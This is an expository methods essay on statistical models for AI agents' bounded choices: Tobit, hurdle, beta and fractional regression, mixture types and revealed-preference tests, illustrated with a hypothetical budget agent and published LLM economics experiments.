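One of their benchmarks was WebShop, a simulated online shop. Of 500 runs, 192 ended because the parser couldn't read the agent's output. The researchers excluded these runs because malformed output comes from the agent and is plausibly correlated with failure at the task. Of the remaining 308, the agent finished 163 and ran out of steps in 145. Those 145 runs lasted 30 steps, compared with an average of 9.9 for the finished ones, probably because their tasks were harder. An evaluator who looked only at finished runs would have missed them, almost half of this sample. The agent's stated confidence wouldn't have revealed the problem, because it was nearly the same in both groups.

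Excluding the parser failures avoids one bad assumption, but those runs were 38% of the total, and if they were the difficult ones, the other 308 make the agent look better than it is. Raghu and colleagues recommend *inverse probability weighting* for such cases. If runs of a certain kind produce readable output half the time, each readable run of that kind counts double. *Doubly robust* methods add a model of the missing outcomes and give the right answer if either the weights or that model is correct. Both approaches need recorded features, such as task length, that predict which runs will fail to parse.

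Even a fixed step limit causes a problem when an agent spends in steps. Suppose the software stops the budget agent after 30 steps, when it has spent 60%. Entering this run as censored at 60 would violate the Tobit model's assumption that a run's limit gives no information about its latent value except that the value lies beyond the limit. A cap of 100 meets that assumption because it is the same whatever the agent intends. But an agent that spends faster will have both a higher total when the run stops and a higher final total, so the total at step 30 does give information about the latent value.

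Researchers studying patients can only correct for this afterwards, but an evaluator can often resume an agent's stopped runs from the saved state. Raghu and colleagues did something similar to validate their scoring formula, running many continuations from the stopping point.

### Unequal spreads

Unequal spreads mostly affect the standard errors in an ordinary regression, but in a Tobit model they also bias the estimated means, because the model uses σ to estimate how far the censored values lie beyond the limit.

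Suppose two agents both have a latent mean of 90, but one has a standard deviation of 30 and the other 10. Their plain averages are 82.4 and 89.2. With unlimited data, a Tobit model that gives both agents the same σ will estimate a σ of about 20 and latent means of 86.9 and 91.3. This shrinks the false difference from 6.8 points to 4.4, but the steadier agent still looks bolder. Giving each agent its own σ removes the difference. Spread is likely to differ between agents, temperatures and reasoning settings, so separate values of σ should be the default.

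### Tails that aren't normal

The latent mean is 63% of the interior average plus 37% of the average that the agent would have chosen in the other runs without the limit. The interior average can be calculated from the recorded choices, but the other average has to be estimated, and assuming the latent choices are normally distributed puts it at about 121. If it were actually 105, the latent mean would be 84, and if it were 200, the latent mean would be 119. The same 100 recorded choices are compatible with all three values of the unobserved average.

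The result depends much less on the shape of the latent distribution if that distribution is at least symmetric. Repeating the hand solution gives a latent mean of 88 with a flat distribution, which has no tails, and 91 with a logistic distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal. The greater risk is a lopsided distribution, as with an agent that usually spends moderately but would occasionally spend several times the budget.

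The econometrician James Powell proposed two methods that don't require normality, and *Testing identifying assumptions in Tobit Models* lists both among the alternatives. His 1986 method requires only symmetry. The upper limit cuts off one tail, so the method cuts off the other at the same distance from the centre. If the latent mean is 90 and the limit is 100, the method raises every choice below 80 to 80. The result is symmetric around 90, so its average is 90. Because the cutoff depends on the centre, the computer tries values until the two agree.

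Powell's 1984 method is a censored median regression and doesn't need symmetry either. It relies on the fact that clipping doesn't change a median below the limit. For a latent median of β₀ + β₁x, it chooses the coefficients that minimise the sum of

|y − min(100, β₀ + β₁x)|

A drawback of median regression is that it may give little information about the size of an effect when most of a condition's runs are at the limit. When the instruction raises the budget agent's latent mean from 90 to 110, the recorded median rises from 90 to 100, so the regression can show only that the effect is at least 10 points.

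*Censored quantile regression* solves this by using a lower point of the distribution. The 30th percentile, the value that 30% of the runs fall below, is under the limit in both conditions and rises from 74.3 to 94.3, the full 20 points. With 100 runs per condition, the standard error of that difference is about 5.6, compared with 4.8 for a Tobit model with one σ, which is a fairly small increase in exchange for protection against odd tails. But the result describes the agent's more cautious runs. It equals the effect on the latent mean only if the instruction moves all the runs by the same amount, which can't be checked for the runs at the limit.

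### Testing the assumptions

An evaluator can compare the fitted curve with the recorded choices before running a formal test. For the budget agent, a normal distribution with a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 30 predicts about 16 runs below 60, 21 between 60 and 80, 26 between 80 and 100, and 37 at the limit. If the record had 40 runs between 60 and 80 and hardly any between 80 and 100, the normal curve would clearly be the wrong shape, even if it matched the 37 runs at the limit.

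In *Testing identifying assumptions in Tobit Models*, Acerenza, Bartalotti and Veneri turn this comparison into a formal test. They divide the outcomes into those at the limit and four bands of interior values. At every value of the predictor, they compare each group's observed share with the share the fitted model implies. The test rejects the model if the largest discrepancy is too big to be chance. It can respond to non-normal errors, unequal spreads, a curved relationship, or a predictor related to the unobserved causes of the outcome, whereas older tests mostly examined one assumption and took the others for granted.

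Testing whether a Tobit model holds takes more data than most evaluators have. In simulations where the model was true, a test that should have rejected it 5% of the time did so in 14.2% of samples of 1,000, 11.0% of samples of 2,000 and 6.2% of samples of 5,000. The test also often missed real violations. When the predictor had a correlation of about −0.22 with the unobserved causes, enough to bias its estimated effect by about 10%, the test rejected the model in only 10.8% of samples of 5,000. An evaluator who assigns prompts at random rules out that violation by design. The researchers also prove that no test can verify a Tobit model, because a false model can always produce the same observable data as a true one.

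The test can still be decisive. It rejected an extended version of the Tobit model on data about the working hours of about 3,300 married women, where roughly a quarter of the observations were zero.

A simulation is more practical with a few hundred runs. The evaluator chooses known values, such as a latent mean of 90 and standard deviations of 24 between runs and 18 between wordings, and generates data with the planned number of wordings and runs. The evaluator then clips the data at 0 and 100 and fits the model planned for the real record. Over 1,000 repetitions, the estimated means should average close to 90, and about 950 of the 95% intervals should contain 90. If only 700 do, the intervals are too narrow, perhaps because the model ignores the wordings or has too few of them to estimate τ.

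The next step is to violate one assumption at a time in the simulated data, by adding a long upper tail, giving the agents different spreads or rounding the answers to tens, to see which violations would change the conclusion. Simulation can also correct a test that rejects a true model too often in small samples. The analyst generates many data sets from the fitted model, calculates the test statistic for each, and rejects the model only if the statistic from the real data is extreme among them.

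The evaluator should do all of this before looking at the estimates of interest. Otherwise it's easy to keep changing the model until it produces a result they like.

### A published check on human answers

*The As-If Machine* describes its Tobit check of people's policy attitudes in enough detail for readers to follow the calculation. One group wrote about a policy risk with the help of an AI system called AIM, and a placebo group used it to write about something unrelated. AIM had little effect on attitudes in the first study, on science funding, but a substantial one in the second, on the security of satellites. The researchers wanted to know whether a ceiling had hidden the effect in the first study.

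They modelled the latent answer to each question as β₀ + β₁ × (1 for AIM, 0 for placebo) plus a normal error, with censoring at both ends of the scale. They then compared their estimate of β₁ with the ordinary least-squares estimate. The table shows four of the nine questions, with effects in standard deviations of the recorded answers.

| Question | At the maximum, placebo | At the maximum, AIM | Least squares | Tobit |
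|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit from science (study 1) | 27.4% | 27.6% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Preferred budget share for health research (study 1) | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Personal importance of satellite security (study 2) | 13.7% | 24.8% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Direction of satellite security spending (study 2) | 3.8% | 10.7% | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The first row matters most because more than a quarter of each group gave the highest answer. If AIM had raised latent answers without changing their spread, more people should have reached the maximum, but practically no more did. Accordingly, the Tobit estimate is no larger than the least-squares estimate. Its 95% interval runs from −0.19 to 0.23, wider than the least-squares interval of −0.13 to 0.17, so a modest hidden effect remains possible. In the second study, the Tobit estimates were larger for all seven questions, which means the ceiling had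 hidden part of the effect where there was one.

The model assumes the same σ for both groups, which looks doubtful for the question about personal importance. The placebo group averaged 68.6 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 25.4, while the AIM group averaged 83.1 with a standard deviation of 18.9. A ceiling reduces the spread of the higher group, but probably not by this much. Solving the capped-mean formula separately for each group, using its average and its share of answers at the maximum, gives latent standard deviations of about 27 and 20. The latent means are then 15.6 points apart, or about 0.67 standard deviations of the recorded answers. By this rough calculation, which ignores any answers at zero, about half of the Tobit model's upward correction from 0.62 to 0.72 comes from assuming equal spreads.

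## Models that treat the limit as a separate choice

A Tobit model treats an agent that chooses 100 as slightly bolder than one that chooses 95. But an agent may first decide whether to empty the account, perhaps because of a rule or a habit, and think about an amount only if it decides not to. Similarly, Wooldridge (2009) points out in *Hurdle and “Selection” Models* that it is hard to make sense of how much a family would give to charity if it gave nothing.

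He objects that the Tobit model uses one mechanism to determine both whether an agent chooses the limit and what it chooses otherwise. Under the model, anything that makes the budget agent more likely to choose 100 must also raise its interior choices. If one influence has twice the effect of another on the chance of choosing 100, it must also have twice the effect on the interior amounts.

### Cragg's two-part model

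Cragg's *Some Statistical Models for Limited Dependent Variables* (1971) examines models without this restriction and applies them to the demand for durable goods, which Tobin had also studied. Economists call his best-known alternative a *two-part* or *hurdle* model. Cragg's data clustered at zero, but the budget agent's choices cluster at the upper limit, so the formulas below are reversed. Let x be 1 if the prompt contains a certain instruction and 0 if it doesn't.

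- The probability of choosing 100 is p = Φ(γ₀ + γ₁x).
- An interior choice y has the density φ((y − μ)/σ)/σ divided by Φ((100 − μ)/σ), where μ = β₀ + β₁x.

The division makes the area under the curve below 100 equal to one. (The formula ignores the lower limit, which this agent never chose.) Because each part has its own coefficients, the instruction can change one without changing the other. With a = (100 − μ)/σ, the two parts combine into

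expected choice = 100p + (1 − p) × (μ − σφ(a)/Φ(a))

The last bracket is the interior average, so for the budget agent this is 37 + 0.63 × 72, or 82.4.

The Tobit model is the special case in which p equals 1 − Φ((100 − μ)/σ), so the curve for the amounts also determines the share of runs at the limit. Burke (2009), in *Fitting and interpreting Cragg's tobit alternative using Stata*, points out that software can fit the two parts separately with the same result as fitting them together. They still have to be interpreted together, because if an instruction makes the agent less likely to empty the account but makes it spend more when it doesn't, only the expected choice shows whether total spending goes up or down.

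A Tobit model has to give a variable's effects on the probability of working and on hours worked the same sign. This restriction can matter, as it does in the data on 753 married women's working hours that Stata's manual uses to illustrate the model. In Wooldridge's estimates from the two-part model, more education clearly raised the probability of doing paid work, but its estimated effect on hours among the women who worked was negative, though small enough to be due to chance. A script from Southern Methodist University compares the fit of the two models. The log-likelihood was −3,819.1 for the Tobit model and −3,791.9 for Cragg's two-part model, which has eight more parameters. Twice the difference is 54.3, and if the Tobit model were true, a figure above 15.5 would occur only 5% of the time.

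A two-part model can still fit worse than a Tobit model, however, if it assumes the wrong distribution for the amounts. Wooldridge also tried a version in which the logarithm of hours is normally distributed, and its log likelihood was −3,894.9, worse than the Tobit model's.

Two-part models usually assume that the two decisions are independent once the predictors are taken into account. For the budget agent, this means that in runs where it chose 100, it would otherwise have chosen from the same distribution of amounts as in the other runs of the same prompt. An evaluator needs this assumption to make claims about what the agent would have chosen in those runs if 100 had been unavailable. Describing the recorded choices does not require it, because the record contains both the share of runs at 100 and the interior amounts.

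Wooldridge describes a model that lets the two decisions be correlated, but warns that the data may barely identify the correlation unless some variable affects the first decision and not the second. Such variables are rare in surveys. An evaluator could try to create one. For example, a random half of the runs could require an extra confirmation before the agent can spend its whole budget. This is only a partial solution, because the requirement might also affect how much the agent spends when it doesn't spend everything.

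### An instruction that affects only the limit

Suppose an evaluator adds the line "the account holder dislikes finding the account empty" to the prompt and does 100 runs with it and 100 without. The share of runs in which the agent chooses the limit of 100 falls from 37% to 15%. The interior choices look the same in both conditions, with an average of 72 and a standard deviation of 20.

The two-part model describes this correctly. The probability of choosing 100 falls by 22 percentage points and the interior average doesn't change, so the expected choice falls by 0.22 × 28, or 6.2 points. A Tobit model with the same σ in both conditions gives latent means of about 89 and 78. The table compares its predictions with the recorded choices.

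| | Record, without the line | Record, with it | Tobit, without the line | Tobit, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs at 100 | 37% | 15% | 34% | 21% |
| Average interior choice | 72 | 72 | 74 | 69 |
| Average of all runs | 82.4 | 76.2 | 82.9 | 75.3 |

The Tobit model can reduce the share at 100 only by shifting the whole curve to the left, which also lowers the interior choices. The best fit is a compromise that understates the change at the limit and implies a fall of about 5 points in the interior that didn't happen. An evaluator who relied on it would think that the line makes the agent thriftier in general, and might expect lower spending in tasks where the agent rarely reaches the limit. Giving each condition its own σ is usually wise but doesn't help much here. The latent mean still falls by about 12 points, and σ now appears to fall from 30 to 24.

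The plain averages are much less misleading than the latent means in this example. The Tobit model's estimate of the overall effect is off by only about 1.4 points, so the choice of model matters most to someone who wants to know how the instruction works.

The interior average can stay the same even if the line affected the other runs. Runs that leave the limit may land just below it and raise the average, while the other runs fall and lower it by the same amount. Comparing the full interior histograms, not only their averages, makes this easier to detect.

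### Beta regression with extra weight on the limits

The normal curve is poorly suited to amounts with a limit at each end, so many statisticians use the *beta distribution* instead, which covers values between 0 and 1 and can be shaped like a hump, a slope or a U. With mean μ and precision κ, its standard deviation is √(μ(1 − μ)/(1 + κ)). The budget agent's interior choices, as fractions of the budget, have a mean of 0.72 and a standard deviation of 0.20, which gives a κ of about 4.

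A beta distribution assigns zero probability to exact values of 0 and 1, so it can't by itself describe choices that pile up there. A common workaround replaces each choice y with (y(N − 1) + 0.5)/N, where N is the number of runs. With 100 runs, a choice of 1 becomes 0.995; with 10,000 runs, it becomes 0.99995. Kubinec (2022), in *Ordered Beta Regression*, advises against this because the adjustment depends on the sample size and can greatly change the estimated effects.

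*Zero-and-one-inflated beta regression* handles the limits explicitly:

- The agent chooses 0 with probability p₀.
- It chooses 1 with probability (1 − p₀)q, where q is the chance of choosing 1 among runs that don't choose 0.
- Otherwise, with probability (1 − p₀)(1 − q), its choice comes from a beta distribution with mean μ and precision κ.

Each of p₀, q and μ has its own regression, so every predictor has three coefficients. The model assumes no link between these coefficients, so an instruction can raise the chance of choosing 0, the chance of choosing 1, the interior average, or any combination of the three.

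Kubinec's alternative, *ordered beta regression*, uses one set of coefficients for everything. Let η = β₀ + β₁x be the agent's overall inclination to choose high, and let g(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Two cut points, k₁ and a higher one k₂, mark where the limits take over:

- probability of 0: 1 − g(η − k₁)
- probability of 1: g(η − k₂)
- probability of an interior choice: g(η − k₁) − g(η − k₂), with the amount drawn from a beta distribution with mean g(η)

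A higher η therefore makes a choice of 1 more likely and a choice of 0 less likely, and it raises the interior average. For the budget agent, η is 0.94 and k₂ is 1.48. In this model, an instruction that raised the agent's interior average from 72 to 80 would also have to raise the share at 100 from 37% to 48%. This resembles the Tobit model's restriction, and the line about the empty account would cause the same kind of problem. However, the cut points let this model fit a pile-up of any size, while in a Tobit model the curve determines the size.

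Kubinec considers the inflated model suited to cases where a choice at a limit differs in kind from the rest, and his own ordered model to cases where it differs mainly in intensity. In his example, an index of voting rights in European countries, the inflated model estimated that rising national income made both zero and full suffrage more likely. He finds that result hard to interpret on a single scale of democratic inclusion and prefers the ordered model, which cannot produce it.

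For an AI agent, a similar pattern might be the main finding. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues raised o3-mini's reasoning from medium to high, low and high contributions both became more common. If those contributions had been exactly 0 and 20 tokens, a single coefficient for reasoning could not have described the change, because it can't represent an increase at both limits. An evaluator who expects an intervention to push an agent's choices towards both limits should start with the inflated model.

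Treating the limit as a separate choice makes estimates less precise. Kubinec generated 10,000 artificial data sets and found that the ordered model estimated average effects with much less uncertainty than the inflated model, especially in samples of under 1,000. The inflated model had about twice as many effective parameters. He generated all the data from the ordered model, though, so the results show the gain in precision when that model's assumption is true but don't show how often it is true.

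### Modelling only the average

Papke and Wooldridge (1996), in *Econometric Methods for Fractional Response Variables*, take a more modest approach. They studied what share of a firm's employees joined its pension plan, and about 40% of the shares in their data were exactly 1. Their *fractional regression* specifies only the average:

average of y given x = g(β₀ + β₁x)

The software chooses the coefficients that maximise the sum of y log g + (1 − y) log(1 − g) over all observations. This is the formula for yes-or-no outcomes, but Papke and Wooldridge show that it also works for fractions. If the equation for the average is right, the estimates approach the true coefficients as the data grow, whatever the distribution of y. The usual standard errors can be wrong, so Papke and Wooldridge recommend robust ones.

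Fractional regression assumes nothing about how the decision to go to the limit relates to the choice of amount. In the empty-account example, it would reproduce the two averages of 82.4 and 76.2 exactly. A company needs only those averages to forecast its spending under the present cap. But fractional regression can't show that the change came entirely from runs at 100, which someone worried about empty accounts would want to know.

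Some bounded choices are counts, such as how many of 50 tasks an agent delegates to one peer. *Two-Part Models for Fractional Responses Defined as Ratios of Integers* extends Papke and Wooldridge's method to such data. One of its models contains the one-part version as a special case, so an analyst can test whether modeling the limit as a separate decision improves the fit.

### Choosing between the models

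Models can be compared by likelihood, as they were for married women, whenever one is a special case of the other. For the empty-account example, twice the difference in log likelihood between the two-part and Tobit models is about 6.8. Because the two-part model has two more parameters, a difference that large would occur about 3% of the time if the Tobit model were true. With 50 runs per condition instead of 100, the figure would be about 3.4, which is inconclusive. An evaluator might therefore need several hundred runs to distinguish the models reliably, even though the instruction more than halved the share at 100.

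Analysts can compare models that aren't special cases of each other by how well they predict. In *leave-one-out* comparison, the analyst omits each observation in turn, fits the model to the others, and scores it by how much probability it gives to the omitted one. The model with the highest total score predicts best. If the runs come from several wordings of the prompt, it's better to omit all the runs with one wording at a time, because a model can easily predict one run from others with the same wording.

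These scores can be compared only between models that treat the limits the same way. The two-part and beta models give a choice of 100 a probability, but an ordinary regression gives it a density, which depends on the units. Switching from fractions to percentages would lower the ordinary regression's score by log 100, or about 4.6, for each choice at a limit, but would not change the other models' scores for those choices. In Kubinec's analysis of voting rights, an ordinary regression had the best leave-one-out score. He attributes this to the large number of values between the limits, but the units may have contributed. He also notes that the ordinary regression was the only model that predicted values outside the possible range.

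Simulated data can show where a model goes wrong. The analyst draws many artificial data sets from the fitted model and compares each with the observed data on the features that matter, such as the share at each limit and the interior average in each condition. With ordered beta regression, for example, the computer first draws whether a run is at 0, at 1 or in between, then draws an amount for each interior run. RDocumentation's *ordbetareg* (2025) lists one function in Kubinec's software that plots these comparisons and another that simulates how many observations a study needs.

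Some of these questions can't be settled with data from a single condition, however much there is. Without predictors, the inflated and ordered beta models are equivalent, because each uses four parameters to fit the same distribution. A Tobit model with a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 30 also predicts exactly the same distribution of choices as a two-part model with 37% of runs at 100 and interior choices drawn from the part of the same curve below 100. The assumptions about the link matter only when conditions differ, so the evaluator needs at least two. The range-widening test is a more direct way than any comparison of fit to check whether a choice of 100 stands in for a larger amount.

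### Mixtures of behavioural types

In a two-part model, one agent sometimes goes to the limit and sometimes doesn't. A pile-up could also come from a mixture of types, some of which always choose an extreme. With three types, the distribution of choices is

f(y) = π₁f₁(y) + π₂f₂(y) + π₃f₃(y)

where π₁, π₂ and π₃ are the shares of the types and f₁, f₂ and f₃ describe how each type chooses.

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) looked for such types in the ultimatum game, where refusing an offer leaves both players with nothing. They tested six LLMs with stakes of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. The model played for itself or advised a person, and the other player was a person or another AI. They describe 50 repetitions per combination, after starting with 100, and analyse between 779 and 1,600 valid offers per model. In separate runs, they asked each model for the smallest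 share it would accept.

| Model | Average share offered | Average smallest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

Araujo and Uhlig distinguish three modes. In the payoff-maximising mode, a model offers almost nothing. In the human-like mode, it offers about what people do, typically 40–50%. In the altruistic mode, it gives away well over half. They identified the modes from the offers and the models' stated reasons, without fitting a mixture like the one above. They stress that a single model can show several modes.

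Llama 3.3 70B's average offer of 44.1% looks human, but one regression predicts that it would offer another AI 92% of a $10 stake when playing for itself and 20% when advising a person. Linear regression also works poorly for offers this close to the limit. A more detailed version, which includes interactions between the stake and the players, predicts that Llama playing for itself would offer a person 113% of the $10.

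Offers varied little within most combinations of stake and players. For four of the six models, the detailed regression accounts for 84–94% of the variation. The prompt largely determines the mode for these models, so an evaluator could simply include the stake and the players as predictors. Hidden types would be more useful where choices still differ a lot under the same prompt. This may be true of Mistral, because the regression accounts for only 14% of its variation.

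I doubt that "altruistic" is the right name for the generous mode. Many of the models' explanations describe rejection as the main danger, and when advising a person on how to split $10 with an AI, Mistral recommended keeping $1 to make acceptance likely. That is an overly cautious way to pursue the person's own payoff, though Araujo and Uhlig warn against taking such explanations at face value. A version of the game in which the other player can't refuse would help separate generosity from fear of rejection.

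### Grouping amounts into levels of risk

Sorting amounts into ordered categories also avoids assumptions about them. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, did this with six LLMs, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 100 people. In the investment task, each model was given 60 steps of price history for three assets with low, medium and high volatility. It rated the market's risk from 0 to 100 and then divided its money among the assets. Each model did 100 trials of this task and of two others, flying a drone through wind and judging how urgently a patient needed care.

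The researchers pooled the allocations from all models and people and used an algorithm called *k-means* to sort them into five groups of similar portfolios. They ordered the groups by the average share in the most volatile asset, from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (most aggressive). Then they fitted an *ordered logistic regression* for each model, with x as its own risk rating divided by 100:

probability of level k or lower = g(θₖ − βx)

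The fitted curve gives the expected level at each risk rating. Its average over all ratings, between 1 and 5, is the measure of risk attitude. This measure distinguishes a model that rates the risk as low from one that rates it as high and invests anyway.

On this measure, the six models ranked in the same order in the investment and patient tasks. Their order in the drone task had a rank correlation of only 0.33 with that order, because Grok 4 was the most aggressive model in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. Without Grok 4, the order was the same in all three tasks. This is encouraging evidence that a model's disposition carries over between tasks, but it comes from five models, after leaving out the one that didn't fit.

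The grouping has the advantage that a portfolio entirely in one asset needs no special treatment. It also discards a good deal:

- Differences within a group disappear, so a model can look perfectly consistent while its allocations vary.
- The regression uses only the order of the levels, but the risk measure averages the level numbers, which treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5.
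- The boundaries depend on who else is in the study. Adding a much bolder model could move them and change another model's score without any change in its choices.
- Ordering by the volatile asset ignores how the rest of the money is split. Half in that asset and half in the safest is less risky than half in that asset and half in the middle one.

Grouping can also hide the pile-up, as wide histogram bars do. If an evaluator sorted the budget agent's choices into five equal bands, an instruction that moved every run at 100 down to 90 would leave the band counts unchanged. Giving exact choices of 0 and 100 their own categories avoids this. Ordered beta regression also separates these choices, but keeps the amounts in between ungrouped.

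## Recovering preferences by varying the payoffs

When the payoffs are fixed, an agent that slightly prefers spending to saving can make the same choices as one that cares about almost nothing except spending. If the evaluator gradually lowers the payoff from spending, the first agent will stop spending before the second, and the payoff at which each one stops shows how strongly it prefers to spend.

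### The switching price

Suppose the evaluator pays a bonus on any money the agent leaves in reserve. With a bonus of 40%, every dollar the agent spends costs it $1.40 of reserve. Call that figure P, the price of spending. Without a bonus, P is 1. Let w be the value the agent places on a dollar spent, measured in dollars of reserve. If w stays the same however much the agent has already spent, then spending s dollars out of 100 is worth

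ws + P(100 − s) = 100P + (w − P)s

This is a straight line in s, which economists call *linear utility*, where utility is a number that ranks outcomes by how much an agent prefers them. The best choice is therefore one of the limits, as in the control tasks when actions carry no penalty. The agent should spend everything if w is greater than P and nothing if w is smaller. The amount spent shows only whether w is above or below P, so the evaluator has to learn about w from the price at which the agent switches between the two.

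| Price of spending | Choice | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100 | w is at least 1.0 |
| 1.2 | 100 | w is at least 1.2 |
| 1.4 | 100 | w is at least 1.4 |
| 1.6 | 0 | w is at most 1.6 |
| 1.8 | 0 | w is at most 1.8 |

These choices put w between 1.4 and 1.6. The two rows on either side of the switch set both bounds, and the other three do not narrow the range. The average choice over the five prices is 60, but it depends on which prices the evaluator tested, and would have been 100 with only the first three.

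A choice at the limit bounds w, much as a censored choice bounds a latent value. But w is a rate of exchange between two things the agent can have, so the evaluator can estimate it without supposing that the agent would have spent 130 if it had more money.

An LLM might take the bonus as a hint that its user wants it to save. Raising all prices changes the same trade-off without giving that hint. If the agent has a stable w, both methods should recover it.

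### Weight and curvature

Linear utility doesn't fit the original budget agent, which made interior choices in 63 of its 100 runs. A more flexible formula is the *constant-elasticity* utility function:

U(x₁, x₂) = [αx₁^ρ + (1 − α)x₂^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of two goods, such as money spent and money in reserve (including any bonus). The weight α, between 0 and 1, reflects how much the agent cares about the first good compared with the second. The curvature ρ, which is at most 1, reflects how willing the agent is to swap one good for the other. When the relative price of the first good rises by 1%, the ratio x₁/x₂ falls by about 1/(1 − ρ)%. This elasticity is the same at every price.

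When ρ = 1, the function is linear and w is α/(1 − α). As ρ approaches 0, the agent spends a fixed share of its budget on each good, regardless of prices. When ρ is very negative, it tries to choose nearly equal amounts of the two goods.

Maximising the function within the budget gives the share that the agent spends on the first good:

share = g / (P^r + g), where r = ρ/(1 − ρ) and g = [α/(1 − α)]^(1/(1 − ρ))

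The table shows this share for a weight of 0.6. A price of 0.5 means the agent loses half of whatever it leaves in reserve.

| Curvature ρ | Share spent at P = 0.5 | At P = 1 | At P = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 46% | 55% | 63% |
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 69% | 53% |
| 0.9 | over 99.9% | 98% | 10% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Finding both parameters requires more than one price. An agent that spends 98% at P = 1 could have a weight of 0.6 and a curvature of 0.9, or a weight of 0.98 and a curvature of 0. At P = 2, the first agent spends 10% and the second still spends 98%. The first mildly prefers spending and readily switches to whatever is cheaper, while the second cares about little besides spending.

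*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) estimates α and ρ from real choices using a nonlinear Tobit model, a method taken from Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2007). The model uses the share rather than the logarithm of x₁/x₂, which would allow linear regression but is undefined when either amount is zero. It treats shares of exactly 0 or 1 as censored. Its likelihood is the ordinary Tobit likelihood with the curve for the share in place of the latent mean.

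If ρ is below 1, the curve never reaches 0 or 1, so the model attributes every choice at a limit to the error term, even if the agent chose it deliberately. The model can approximate an agent that always chooses a limit only as ρ approaches 1.

Nor can the data separate values of ρ at or above 1. When ρ is above 1, any mixture of the goods is worse than one of the extremes, so the agent always goes to a limit, just as it does when ρ is 1. It switches at a price of

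[α/(1 − α)]^(1/ρ)

An agent with α = 0.6 and ρ = 1 and an agent with α = 0.69 and ρ = 2 both have a switching price of 1.5, so they would make the same choice at every other price. Chen and colleagues therefore limit ρ to at most 1.

### GPT's budget choices in 2023

Chen and colleagues applied this method to GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. It is far older than the models in use now, so the results are mainly of historical interest. In each decision, the model divided 100 points between two goods at randomly drawn prices. The four pairs of goods were two risky assets; money today and money in a month; money for itself and money for a stranger; and meat and tomatoes. The researchers ran 100 series of 25 decisions for each pair, 10,000 decisions in all, and a parallel experiment with 347 people in the United States.

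In the table of estimates, α is the weight on the better outcome of the risky assets, on money today, on money for oneself, or on meat.

| Goods | α, GPT | α, people | ρ, GPT | ρ, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky assets | 0.508 | 0.618 | 0.488 | 0.335 |
| Today or in a month | 0.504 | 0.513 | 0.466 | 0.981 |
| Self or stranger | 0.512 | 0.735 | 0.520 | 0.330 |
| Meat or tomatoes | 0.501 | 0.583 | 0.491 | 0.386 |

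With these parameters, the formula for the share predicts that at equal prices people would allot themselves 82% of the points and GPT would allot itself 52%. If money for oneself cost twice as much as money for the stranger, people would still take 77%, but GPT's share would fall to 34%.

The human estimate of 0.981 for money over time is close to the boundary. With that curvature, a 10% rise in the price of money today lowers its predicted share from 94% to 10%. An estimate like this mostly reflects people putting all their points into whichever date paid more.

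GPT's α and ρ are both near 0.5 in every domain, even though the domains have little to do with one another. If both were exactly 0.5, the share would be 1/(P + 1), which divides the points in proportion to the two returns. For example, if a point is worth $0.80 to oneself or $0.20 to a stranger, the split would be 80 and 20. GPT gave that answer in a sample response that the researchers published. The estimates may therefore describe a simple way of handling the numbers in the prompt more than they describe patience, generosity or a taste for meat.

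### Consistent with which utility function?

A number-matching rule like this can also look perfectly rational. Economists check whether choices fit any utility function at all with the *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP. If an agent chooses bundle A when it could have afforded bundle B, it reveals that it likes A at least as much as B. It then breaks GARP if it chooses B on an occasion when A would have cost less. (The axiom also rules out longer circles of this kind.)

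Suppose two goods cost $1 and $2 a unit, and an agent with $100 buys 20 units of the first and 40 of the second. The prices then swap, and it buys 40 of the first and 20 of the second. Each time, the other bundle would have cost only $80, so the agent has revealed that it prefers each bundle to the other. The *critical cost efficiency index* measures how serious such contradictions are. This contradiction disappears only if we disregard savings of up to 20%, so the index is 0.8. An agent with no contradictions scores 1.

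The economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of choices from budgets satisfies GARP if and only if some well-behaved utility function explains all of them. But Andrews (2026) stresses in *Revealed Rationality* that this function need not be unique, and that coherence doesn't restrict which objective the agent pursues. An agent can therefore get a perfect GARP score by following a fixed policy, such as always keeping everything for itself or always giving everything away.

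Chen and colleagues found average scores for GPT between 0.997 and 0.999, compared with 0.963 to 0.985 for people. They also checked that the model responded to prices, which an agent stuck at one limit would not do. But its scores dropped when the researchers changed how they presented the same budgets:

- When the prompt gave the number of points that one unit cost, instead of the number of units that one point bought, the averages were between 0.698 and 0.901.
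- When the model had to pick from 11 listed combinations, they were between 0.780 and 0.908, and it chose the limits much more often.

The researchers speculate that the model might have picked the first or last option because "all or nothing" is a common pattern in text that lists options. They didn't estimate preferences in either condition because the choices no longer fit a utility function well enough. The near-perfect scores evidently depended on one way of stating prices.

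People who choose consistently in one setting don't necessarily do so in another, either. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) scored how consistently 1,055 shoppers chose in 22 investment decisions and in two years of supermarket purchases. The two scores were uncorrelated. In a second experiment, with 302 other shoppers, consistency scores on tasks about risk, sharing and food were moderately correlated. An evaluator therefore shouldn't assume that an agent that chooses consistently in a laboratory game will also do so when it buys supplies for a company.

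### Random utility

The same agent may choose differently when it faces the same prices again. *Random utility* models allow for this by adding a random part to the value of each option. The usual version, the *logit* model, gives option i the probability

exp(βVᵢ) / Σ exp(βVⱼ)

where Vᵢ is the part of the option's value that the researcher models, and the sum covers all the options. The *precision* β determines how closely choices follow those values. At zero, the agent chooses every option equally often. At high precision, it almost always chooses the best one.

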